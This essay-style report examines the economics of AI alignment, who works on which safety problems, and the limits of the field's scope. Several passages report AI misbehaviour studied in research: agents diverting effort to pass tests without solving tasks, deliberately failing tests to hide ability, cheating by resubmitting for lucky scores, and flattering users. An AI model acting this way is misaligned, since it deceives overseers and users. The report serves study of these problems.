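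*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who argues that economists would think harder about the economics of artificial general intelligence if they believed, as AI scientists do, that it was close. The paper comes from the post-growth tradition, which doubts that societies should pursue economic growth for its own sake. It treats alignment as an economic problem as well as a technical one, and proposes separating AI development from the profit motive and governing AI as a commons. This is work on principals' aims, though removing the profit motive would require overcoming resistance from the companies that depend on it.

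According to *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), research on the economics of highly capable AI has focused on growth, distribution, and the concentration of power and wealth. A smaller literature covers how institutions should govern large numbers of AI agents. None of these subjects is short-termism itself, though the concentration of power and wealth and the role of institutions come close.

### Economists who have taken up alignment

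In 2025 and 2026 some economists also began to write about alignment. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, lists several of their papers. Ely and Szentes (2025) treat AI as software that spreads itself under natural selection. Chassang (2026) asks whether alignment with human welfare can survive in a population of interacting agents. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) study the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development.

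Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements but writes in his own name, asks whether markets would discipline a misaligned AI system. In his model, a firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which spends some of it on useful work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the diverted task. It diverts capacity up to the point where

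m × (extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here b is the capacity it diverts, and ψ and b₀ are constants that set how attractive the score is. The quantity m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms together. If the disaster would destroy half of output, m is 0.95 when the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and 0.8 when it is 40 per cent.

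Price changes limit how much capacity the agent diverts. When it diverts more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer staff and wages fall. Lower wages raise the profit from the remaining useful work, which gives the agent more reason to do it. But diversion also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers m. This reduces the agent's reward for useful work but not its reward for the test score, so it diverts still more. Because of these two opposing effects, an economy can settle into either low or high diversion.

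The part of Pinter's paper relevant to short-sighted principals is about investors. Each investor accounts for the risk of disaster but treats it as fixed, even though their combined investments increase it. Under the conditions Pinter sets out, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would make people better off. This result does not always hold. In an example with two industries, software and consumer devices, expanding AI in devices makes software scarce and expensive, which draws the software agents back to useful work. In that example, a charge on AI capacity helps in one industry and does harm in the other.

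Pinter finds that if all firms spend more on verifying AI agents without changing their AI capacity, people are not necessarily better off. The checks free capacity for useful work, which raises demand for staff and therefore wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes part of the gain. A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can still help. These results come from a hypothetical economy, and Pinter asked AI models for plausible parameter values, so his finding that diversion is low for now is only suggestive. But an economist would think to look for this kind of wage effect, while the models used in alignment research leave out wages altogether.

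*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies mechanism design to AI. This branch of economics is about designing rules for people who know things the designer doesn't. In the paper, the designer tests an AI agent and then decides which actions to permit. The agent may have the wrong preferences, and it may hide its abilities by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot pretend to be more capable than it is. In the simplest version, the right action is a number, say 10. An agent with a bias of 3 would prefer 13, and if it chose 13, the designer's loss would be the square of the difference, which is 9.

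If more capable agents have smaller biases, the designer can do as well as if she knew everything about the agent. She offers more freedom to agents that show more ability, so capable agents have no reason to hide theirs. If more capable agents have larger biases, she would want to restrict the ones that do well on tests, so capable agents will do badly on purpose. She then learns nothing useful from testing, and the best she can do is offer every agent the same set of permitted actions. Anyone deciding how much to trust a company's pre-release tests would want to know which case applies.

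The paper takes the designer's wishes as given. If the designer is a lender who wants loans signed this quarter, a better mechanism gets more loans signed. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work with a grant from its Alignment Project, which suggests that economists respond to what others want from them, but here they responded with work on training. In terms of the two-worker example, the institute paid the economist to do the researcher's job. That may still be money well spent, because economists have tools from mechanism design that few alignment researchers have, but it does not fill the gap in work on incentives.

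### Tasks closer to training

A single category like "training work" is too broad for the tasks that bear on short-sighted principals. These tasks require different skills, and most need contributions from both alignment researchers and governance specialists.

| Task | Who gives up least by doing it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether ratings reward dependence | Researchers at AI companies | Experiments and long-term surveys |
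| Writing model specifications | Philosophers and lawyers, with alignment researchers | Training runs that show what each rule changes |
| Building audits | Alignment researchers | Rules about who sees the results and what follows |
| Setting liability | Lawyers and economists | Estimates of how likely a disaster is |
| Setting pay horizons | Economists and company boards | Records of what AI systems forecast |
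| Writing competition rules and treaties | Lawyers and diplomats | Tests that show whether a party is complying |

Sharma and colleagues could study what users' ratings reward partly because two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which held the conversations and the ratings. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so they could also follow the ratings over a year, which no outside economist could have done without the data. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

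Economists are well placed to explain the increase. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers remain unsure why it happened. The people leaving ratings may have changed. Conversations about sensitive subjects also became more common, though the potential for distortion rose within those subjects too. Economists often have to separate a change in the people measured from a change in what those people do. They also run surveys that follow the same people for years, while Sharma and colleagues could look at only one conversation at a time and so could rarely tell what a user did afterwards.

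Researchers can study other parts of the question without access to a company. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested whether talking to a flattering model made people trust it more and want to use it again. Participants clearly preferred AI that gave unconditional validation, across different scenarios and kinds of people. That preference could reward companies for building such AI. Psychologists can run a study like this with volunteers and a chatbot, but people who train models have to change the training so that it stops rewarding flattery.

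A model specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, has to guide a system in situations its writers did not foresee. Lawyers and economists call an agreement with unavoidable gaps an incomplete contract, and they have long studied how courts and customs fill the gaps. Pinter credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, with connecting this work to alignment in 2019. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, the constitution's first two authors, trained as philosophers. A philosopher or lawyer may therefore give up less by drafting a specification than a machine learning specialist would.

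Someone must also test whether a written rule changes what a model does. Suppose a lawyer drafts a rule that a system should mention serious later harms before it helps with a short-term target. An alignment researcher could train one model with the rule and another without it, then count how often each warns a sales manager about problems next year. The lawyer could not run this test alone, and the researcher might not have thought to exempt managers who have already heard the warning.

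Audits are the work that most clearly belongs to alignment researchers, partly because even they find them hard. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no solution within the permitted scope. If a company with full access to its own models missed the problem, someone from outside the field would probably do worse.

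An audit of a short-sighted principal would need different tests. The auditor would give the system an order that is profitable now and costly later, and record whether it carries out the order, comments on it or declines. Alignment researchers could write such a test in weeks. People who know how regulators work should decide whether the result should go to the company, its customers or a regulator, and whether a bad result should stop a sale.

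### Tasks that need lawmakers, boards and diplomats

In Krueger's example, a developer could earn a billion dollars by risking everybody's life. If liability law valued each of the 8,000 expected deaths at $10 million, the expected harm would be $80 billion, or 80 times the gain. But making the developer pay afterwards would not deter anyone, since nobody would be left to sue. Even a much smaller disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid more than a fraction of the damage. The law would have to charge developers before release or require them to buy insurance, which they might not be able to get.

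Working this out takes knowledge of courts, insurance and bankruptcy that an alignment researcher would need years to acquire. Estimating the chance is alignment work, because a lawyer cannot tell whether it is one in a million or one in a thousand, and the charge would be a thousand times larger in the second case.

Setting pay horizons depends less on technical knowledge. The plant manager who postpones maintenance would take more care if her company held back half of her bonus for five years. But the deferred half would also depend on her successor's mistakes and the state of the market, so she would want more pay for the risk or would leave for a rival that pays bonuses in full each year. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, and knowing how to train AI systems doesn't help anyone choose between three years and five. An engineer could still help by making the scheduling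 system record its forecasts, so that after five years the board could see whether the manager had ignored a warning or had bad luck.

Competition rules call for legal judgement about who gains from them. Critch uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. He wants technical researchers to anticipate such demands and make it possible to meet them. Daniel Filan objected that many demands are unjust or ineffective. When an industry captures its regulator, for example, the rules tend to be lenient towards established companies and strict towards newcomers. Critch replied that he valued the EU's data protection law, even if its details were imperfect, because governments had started to say what companies' systems may do with people's data. He agreed with Filan that researchers should serve only legitimate demands.

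That agreement leaves researchers with a judgement they are poorly equipped to make. Suppose a large AI company lobbies for a rule that every system must pass a test costing $50 million. An alignment researcher who builds the test may believe she is protecting the public, when its main effect is to keep small competitors out of the market. A competition lawyer would check for that effect first, and would also know whether rivals who agreed to delay their next models would be breaking cartel law.

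Technical and political work depend on each other most closely in treaties. Diplomats have to find terms that several governments will accept, and those governments will want to know how to detect violations. Kosoy made a similar point about AI systems that would serve a whole population. Such systems would need software that is hard to hack and a theory of how to combine many people's preferences, and then somebody would have to persuade politicians to adopt them.

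### When AI does alignment research

All these costs could change if AI systems take over part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents did alignment research with little help. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information, out of other, mostly small models.

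Five agents at a time worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. Each read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor and received a score from a separate evaluator. Then it tried again, drawing on the others' results. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It was a geometric average over three to five public tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

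On all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If all five agents ran throughout, passing the best human idea cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for a single human idea.

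The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. This put the people at a large disadvantage, since one bad result out of five cancelled the rest. In three of the seven cases, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. According to Anthropic's own summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people. On deception, the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

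Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. If that is right, the numbers in the two-worker example need revising, but it is not obvious in which direction.

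Suppose agents let the researcher produce 40 units of training work a year instead of 10, while her incentive work stays at 4. She now gives up 10 units of training work for each unit of incentive work, instead of 2.5. That would favor staying in training work if its value held, but if everyone has such agents, training work becomes plentiful and further units are worth less. If a unit is worth a fifth of what it was, her 40 units are worth 8 of the old ones, and she gives up the equivalent of only 2 old units for each unit of incentive work. And if the agents do as well without her as with her, as they did in those 60 runs, she adds almost nothing by staying and should move to any useful task the agents cannot do.

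The experiment covered ten failures, all measurable by public tests or automated audits. None concerns what happens to users over months or what a system does with a short-sighted order. A researcher who turned the findings on dependence into a reliable test would give the agents something to work on, and might achieve more than by inventing another training method herself. But the test would also be a proxy, and agents that make 150 attempts on it would quickly find its weak points. If it rewarded a model for suggesting that users talk to a friend, the agents might produce a model that suggests this at the end of every answer.

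People would also have to check the agents. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. They used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to confirm the cheating. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, since the agents' intentions still tend to show in their written reasoning, but does not expect this to hold for every future model.

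AI agents can help economists and lawyers too, and Pinter acknowledges using them in his research. An agent could draft a hundred bonus schemes in an afternoon. But Chen's agents improved because they got a score after every half-hour of training, and nobody can score a bonus scheme that fast. A company that moves from annual to five-year bonuses has to wait about five years to see whether its managers looked after the machines.

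## Neglectedness: where one more researcher adds most

A researcher deciding whether to leave alignment for work on company incentives also needs to know how many people already do each kind of work. If hundreds of people are improving training methods, they have probably tried the most promising ideas. If only a few study what short-sighted owners will do with AI, a newcomer may still find a simple idea that nobody has tried.

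Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives for its size. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, combines it with importance, the good that solving the problem would do, and tractability, the share of the problem that extra work would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* acknowledges a particular debt to the work of Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Multiplying the three terms gives the value of one more worker:

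Good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in the workforce) × (percentage growth in the workforce ÷ extra worker)

Neglectedness, the last term, depends only on how many people already work in an area. One more person enlarges a workforce of 600 by about 0.17 per cent and a workforce of 50 by 2 per cent.

The calculation is simple if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of the workforce solves the same additional share of the problem. With N workers, importance I and a constant c for tractability, the good done is I × c × ln N, so one more worker adds about I × c / N. For equally tractable problems, the value of one more worker is therefore proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it.

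Suppose 600 people work on getting AI systems to follow instructions and 50 work on correcting the short-sighted aims of the companies that own the systems. Suppose also that the two problems are equally important and that doubling the number of people in either field solves another 5 per cent of its problem. The larger field then needs 600 more people to make the same progress as the smaller one would with 50 more, so a newcomer who is equally good at both jobs adds twelve times as much in the smaller field. If she is only a quarter as productive there, she still does three times as much good as she would in the larger field, but she loses the advantage if she is a twelfth as productive.

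The advantage shrinks as people move to the smaller field. Once 50 have moved, the fields have 550 and 100 workers, and the ratio has fallen from 12 to 5.5. Someone who needs three years to learn economics should consider how many others will have moved by the time she finishes.

The twelvefold figure also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress grows with the square root of the workforce, the newcomer adds only about 3.5 times as much in the smaller field. In principle, one could estimate this from a field's history by comparing how much of the problem people had solved at several dates with the work done by then. Alignment researchers would struggle to do this because they do not agree on how much of their problem they have solved.

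When a field is small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, a newcomer will get stuck too. The argument from neglectedness works best where people have stayed away for reasons unrelated to the problem's importance or difficulty. Short-sighted use of AI partly meets this condition. Much of the harm falls on outsiders and on people not yet born, who cannot hire researchers to study it. But they also cannot press for a remedy, which makes the problem harder to solve.

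### How many people work on each problem

A detailed count from September 2025 lists 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with about 620 full-time workers, and 45 doing policy research, forecasting, government work or advocacy on AI safety, with about 490. Three years earlier, the same compiler had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. On the 2025 figures, AI governance as a whole is only slightly more neglected than technical work. If the two fields are equally important and tractable, a newcomer would add only about 1.3 times as much in governance, and an alignment researcher who is much better at technical work would add more by staying in technical work.

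The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, not the 10 listed. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the most relevant subjects. The list omits some Chinese groups and people who work on safety at organisations that don't specialise in it.

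The figures for companies are especially uncertain. The count lists 15 technical safety workers and 10 governance workers at OpenAI. Another count, of four leading AI companies, lists about 200 full-time safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The four companies together have about 373 safety staff, or 3.4 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. The two figures for OpenAI differ so much that they are probably based on different definitions of safety work.

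80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and on many other risks in the tens. The 1,000 figure is rounder and covers a field with different boundaries. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, so its recent comparisons are mostly between AI problems.

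Gradual disempowerment is the closest of these problems to short-termism, since competitive pressure drives much of it. 80,000 Hours gives no headcount for it but names four organisations where people might do relevant research. The 2025 count lists five people working on AI safety at the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which led the original paper, eight at Forethought, five at Rethink Priorities and 15 at Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), which is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. All four organisations also work on other problems, so probably far fewer than the total of 33 work full-time on gradual disempowerment there. The count has no category for economics and misses economists such as Pinter.

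If 620 people work on technical safety and 33 on gradual disempowerment, a newcomer adds about 19 times as much on disempowerment, provided the two are equally important and tractable. That condition is doubtful. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) places gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities", which it considers more speculative. If there is a one-in-five chance that disempowerment matters as much as misalignment, and otherwise it does not matter at all, the newcomer still adds about four times as much on average by working on it.

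At first, much of what a new researcher adds will be information. 80,000 Hours says that another little-studied danger, the use of AI to seize power, may turn out to be less pressing once more people have looked into it. In its profile of gradual disempowerment, it says it doesn't know which measures would help most and recommends research, particularly by people trained in philosophy, history, economics, sociology or political science. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with measurement, such as tracking how much influence people and AI systems each have over the economy, politics and culture. A few people could make useful progress on that, and their results would show whether hundreds more should follow.

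How neglected a field is also depends on how many people are about to enter it. By a rough estimate from spring 2026, research fellowships, most of them technical, will produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates this year, against some hundreds for governance. If one technical graduate in ten found a permanent job in the field, the technical workforce would grow by about a third. But employers are short of senior researchers who can supervise the newcomers, and of people who understand both AI and policy, so someone with experience in both could be scarce in either field. There are also too few people assessing applications for AI safety grants, only a few dozen worldwide, so a good project may wait for money even when a donor is willing to fund it.

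Neglect also varies a lot within governance. Michael Dickens, who reviewed 34 areas and 77 organisations for Rethink Priorities, found that policy advocacy and communication are neglected. An economist who has designed a good rule on bonuses may therefore do more by explaining it to legislators than by designing another.

Defining a problem narrowly can easily make it look neglected. The 2025 count puts only 11 people under multi-agent alignment, which deals with how several AI systems behave together. But splitting a problem with 600 workers into twelve equal parts gives each part 50 workers and a twelfth of the importance, so a newcomer adds as much value as before.

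### Scholars who help a little and lobbyists who oppose

Thousands of scholars study managers who neglect the long term, companies that capture their regulators, and harm to outsiders. Few of them have AI in mind, but some of their findings about banks and power companies will also apply to AI developers. Research on short-sighted use of AI could therefore look crowded or almost empty, depending on how much of this work is counted.

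The same difficulty arises in alignment. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that university research outside the specialist organisations deserves much more credit than it gets. A commenter replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that the benefit from researchers pursuing other goals would diminish quickly.

One can give each adjacent scholar partial credit, though the answer then depends heavily on how much. Suppose 5,000 scholars study short-termism and regulation in general, 50 people study them for AI, and 600 work on alignment:

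| Credit for each adjacent scholar | Equivalent workers on short-sighted use of AI | How much more a newcomer adds there than in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 12 times |
| 2 per cent | 150 | 4 times |
| 10 per cent | 550 | 1.1 times |

The table understates the relative value of adding a researcher to short-termism because it leaves out researchers whose work helps alignment indirectly. If there are also 5,000 of those, and all adjacent researchers count for 10 per cent, alignment has the equivalent of 1,100 workers and short-termism has 550, so a newcomer adds twice as much on short-termism. Nobody can observe the right percentage, but it is probably higher for questions about bonuses, which change little when the manager uses AI, than for questions about how users come to depend on a chatbot.

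Some people also work against the reforms, and the usual formula leaves them out. For example, a company that profits from quick sales may pay lobbyists to stop a rule that would slow those sales. Suppose the chance that a reform passes equals the reformers' share of everyone working for or against it. With 50 reformers and 50 lobbyists, the chance is 50 per cent, and one more reformer raises it by about half a percentage point. With 500 lobbyists, the chance is about 9 per cent, and one more reformer adds only a sixth of a point. In this example, another reformer adds a third as much when the lobbyists outnumber the reformers ten to one, even though the cause looks more neglected.

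Technical work on alignment seldom has opponents of this kind, because a company that sells AI systems usually wants them to follow instructions.

### What companies will pay for

In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Critch used companies' motives to predict which problems will stay neglected. He argued that companies will not neglect getting an AI system to do what a person wants, "because it's so profitable". Most of the economy sells things to individual customers and companies, who pay for systems that do what they want. He counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict which films people would like, as an alignment problem. In his view, academics took little interest in alignment until AI began to make money, and alignment's later popularity had nothing to do with the risk of extinction.

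Critch expected transparency, the ability to see how a system reaches its decisions, to become profitable later. In 2020 he knew of no company that was beating its rivals because its engineers understood their systems better, and he had seen no advertisements for transparency engineers. He thought they would be in high demand within ten years. He also hoped companies would come to profit from making their systems fair and from being accountable for what they do.

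Critch thought that commerce would not solve the problem of cooperation between AI systems with different owners, especially across borders, where no single regulator can impose a rule. He compared it to the case of a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody obtained the insurer's approval. The patient, the doctor and the administrator could each have checked, but none clearly had to. He expects the worst AI failures to be like this, with no person or company obviously at fault.

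If he is right, a company will pay researchers to make its sales system obey its managers, but nobody will pay them to work out how the whole industry could stop chasing quarterly figures. He thought popular fields could still be worth working in, since they can teach researchers things they will need elsewhere. But he would advise someone indifferent between robustness and transparency to choose transparency, and someone indifferent between transparency and cooperation to choose cooperation.

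In his 2020 essay, Critch added scores for neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 to his scores for helpfulness. All scores are out of 10, and the 2030 scores are forecasts. These are six of his ten fields:

| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
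| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning scores lowest on neglectedness because advertisers have always needed to know what people want. Interpretability's score falls fastest because Critch expected companies to need it to develop products quickly. He thought that work on side effects would remain fairly neglected because courts find it easier to punish harm with one responsible party than harm that several parties cause together. He uses "accountability" to mean the ability to hold people and institutions responsible for what their machine-learning systems do. He noted that a drug company needs permission to develop a synthetic virus and must accept outside audits, while in 2020 a technology company could develop a dangerous AI system in private under its own rules.

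Critch called the scores entirely subjective and wrote the essay with almost no deference to other researchers. The scores also reflect more than headcount. In 2020 he gave human-robot interaction a 4 for neglect, partly because he wanted the whole field of AI to move towards it, and said he would have given it a 3 based on size alone.

Little of Critch's case rests on neglect alone. In his exchange with Sammy Martin, Christiano wanted to know why Critch considered other work much more important than alignment "even before considering neglectedness". Critch scores accountability 7 for neglect and 8 for helpfulness, and preference learning 1 for each. Multiplying the scores, which Critch does not do and which is hard to justify with such rough numbers, puts accountability 56 times ahead. Someone who considers the two fields equally helpful would put it only seven times ahead.

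### How the forecasts look in 2026

The forecast for preference learning has largely come true. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their assistants partly on signals about which answers people prefer, so research on it no longer depends on people worrying about AI risk.

Interpretability has grown too. The 2025 count lists ten interpretability organisations with 122 people, and dates all ten to 2021 or later. The figure of 122 is rough, because the compiler gave each organisation one category and put all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety workers under interpretability. Anthropic is the largest of the ten, which fits Critch's expectation that companies would pay for this work. But that doesn't show whether they pay to understand their systems better or to build the next one sooner, and Critch said he might lose enthusiasm for the field if it came to serve only commercial or military aims.

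Progress on accountability has been more mixed. Three organisations that specialise in testing AI systems, all founded in 2023, had about 100 people between them in 2025. Half worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the rest at METR and Apollo Research. This growth fits Critch's prediction that accountability would become somewhat less neglected by 2030. He had hoped that companies would find it profitable, but so far governments have paid for much of it. These testers mostly study what a system can do and whether it misbehaves, so their work reveals little about the aims of the system's owner.

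Multi-agent alignment is the smallest group, with 11 people, though the count omits academics who study group decisions without considering AI safety. Critch expected the field of social choice to remain fairly neglected, and these figures are consistent with that.

### When customers cannot see the difference

Commercial incentives to align AI are weaker where customers cannot tell alignment from something that only looks like it. Users approved of the version of GPT-4o that flattered them, so for a time OpenAI's ratings favored flattery. A company can spend heavily on building what customers say they like and still neglect the cases where customers are wrong about what is good for them.

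Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and a co-author surveyed such cases in 2022. They considered three aims both highly important and highly neglected: making AI systems honest, keeping them from gathering more power than they need, and getting them to make moral decisions. Only a handful of people were working on the last two.

Commercial incentives may not produce AI systems that limit their own power or are fully honest. A system that limits its own power would be less useful to a company or an army, and customers may dislike full honesty when the truth is unpleasant. Hendrycks and his co-author list these criticisms without necessarily sharing them. They also expected honesty to attract more researchers soon, so their ratings may already be out of date.

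Hendrycks and his co-author distinguish people's preferences about particular tasks from their enduring values, which helps to settle how far Critch's argument reaches. Task preferences, such as which summary of a book people like, are commercially valuable because customers prefer cleverer systems, while enduring values such as wellbeing, knowledge and friendship are harder to sell. Hendrycks and his co-author want systems that can forecast how a choice affects these values over time and recognise, for example, that studying may be unpleasant now and worthwhile later. They also want AI systems that help people find inconsistencies in their own moral views, which nobody was building in 2022. That work comes closest to helping short-sighted principals, but they gave it their lowest rating for tractability, so a newcomer might achieve nothing even if nobody else is working on it.

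Critch is probably right about task preferences, but much less clearly right about enduring values. As a rough test, a company has good reason to prevent a failure if the paying customer would soon notice it and mind. A sales manager who finds that an AI system has put fake orders in her accounts will complain within days. If the system flatters her, she may never notice. If it sells her customers something they will regret in a year, she may notice and not mind.

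An alignment researcher can therefore find neglected work without leaving her field. She could, for example, develop a way to measure how a sales system's advice affects customers a year later. The system's owner has little reason to pay for this, and an economist would find it hard to do without her help.

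## Scope creep, and problems that no field owns

An alignment researcher who measures how an AI sales system's advice affects customers after a year is still doing something close to her usual work. If she finds that the advice harms customers because of quarterly sales targets, she might go on to study how companies set those targets, and then how stock markets reward companies for meeting them. Each step is reasonable, but by the end she is assessing investors with methods meant for training AI systems, and her colleagues cannot tell whether her work is any good. This is scope creep, in which a field's task gradually widens until its methods and tests of success no longer fit.

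People easily confuse scope creep with concept creep, a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way words for harm widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep, and to milder acts, such as unintended or one-off ones, which he calls vertical creep. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, find both in the word "safety". They start from safety science, the engineering tradition behind nuclear plants and aircraft, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, the word has spread horizontally to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to emotional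 wellbeing.

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) applies that term to individual experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the claims and found no such effects.

A list of risks can grow, an expert can trespass on another field, and a field can widen its task, each without the others. The discussion paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 listed disruption of labour markets among the risks, but a longer list does not by itself change engineers' work. An expert can trespass in a single interview while her field carries on as before. A field that hires economists as it grows may widen its task without trespassing, though it still needs a test of success that its engineers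 and its economists both accept.

The researcher studying sales targets risks trespassing because her question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. The question of what killed the dinosaurs, for example, needs evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne thinks experts who notice that they face a hybridized question should usually either acquire the missing expertise or stop giving confident answers. They may still investigate and make conditional claims. An alignment researcher could say, "If economists are right that deferred bonuses make managers more patient, then a system that records its forecasts will help boards use those forecasts," without needing to know whether the economists are right.

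She might reply that her skills carry over. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. One group first learned how water bends light, and that group needed fewer shots to hit the target after the experimenters changed its depth. Someone who has watched AI systems exploit a badly chosen reward may likewise quickly see how a manager will exploit a badly chosen bonus. But Ballantyne points out that people can transfer their skills to another field without having that field's evidence, so she would not know what happened at companies that had already tried the bonus. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how and to whom to defer.

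### Why some safety engineers want a narrower task

The most developed case against widening the scope of AI safety is *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft manuscript by ten University of York researchers, including safety engineers, philosophers and a lawyer. They agree that AI safety should cover more than physical harm, but oppose extending it to systemic harms, meaning broad damage to communities and institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy.

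Their main argument is that the methods of safety engineering do not suit systemic harms. A safety engineer identifies what could go wrong with a system, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. This works for train brakes. But systemic harms arise slowly and indirectly, and depend on political decisions, culture and the economy, so the engineer cannot put a believable number on their likelihood or severity. Fearnley and colleagues cite work that calls such harms in some sense "non-testable", because nobody can identify them from a model's outputs. A test of the lender's sales system can show that a particular letter misleads a borrower, but not that lenders across the country are becoming reckless.

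They also worry that AI safety will be asked to cover too much. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and colleagues borrow a comparison from Reed Albergotti's Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination at work and look after people who had lost their jobs. The agency would presumably do all of this worse, and its purpose would be unclear.

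The comparison is good, but it depends on a fact that Albergotti leaves out. Another US agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, deals with discrimination at work. OSHA's inspectors can ignore a biased promotion because the commission is responsible for noticing it. If Congress abolished the commission, the case for a narrow OSHA would be weaker, though its inspectors would still be poorly trained for the extra work. No comparable agency deals with the problems caused by competition between AI developers. Competition authorities usually try to make companies compete harder.

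The argument about methods is also a problem for alignment researchers who want to use it against others. The risk that a future AI system might escape human control is speculative and distant, and its size depends on political decisions. Fearnley and Habli count extinction as one of the two main ways in which "safety" has spread sideways. So alignment researchers cannot exclude short-termism merely because its harms are diffuse and distant. They need to show that some method works for their own subject but fails for short-termism. They can do this in part, since they can train a small model to deceive and then test ways of stopping it. They could also give a model a profitable but short-sighted order and see what it does. But they cannot build a small model of an industry in which no company dares to slow down, at least not one from which they could learn much about real boards and investors.

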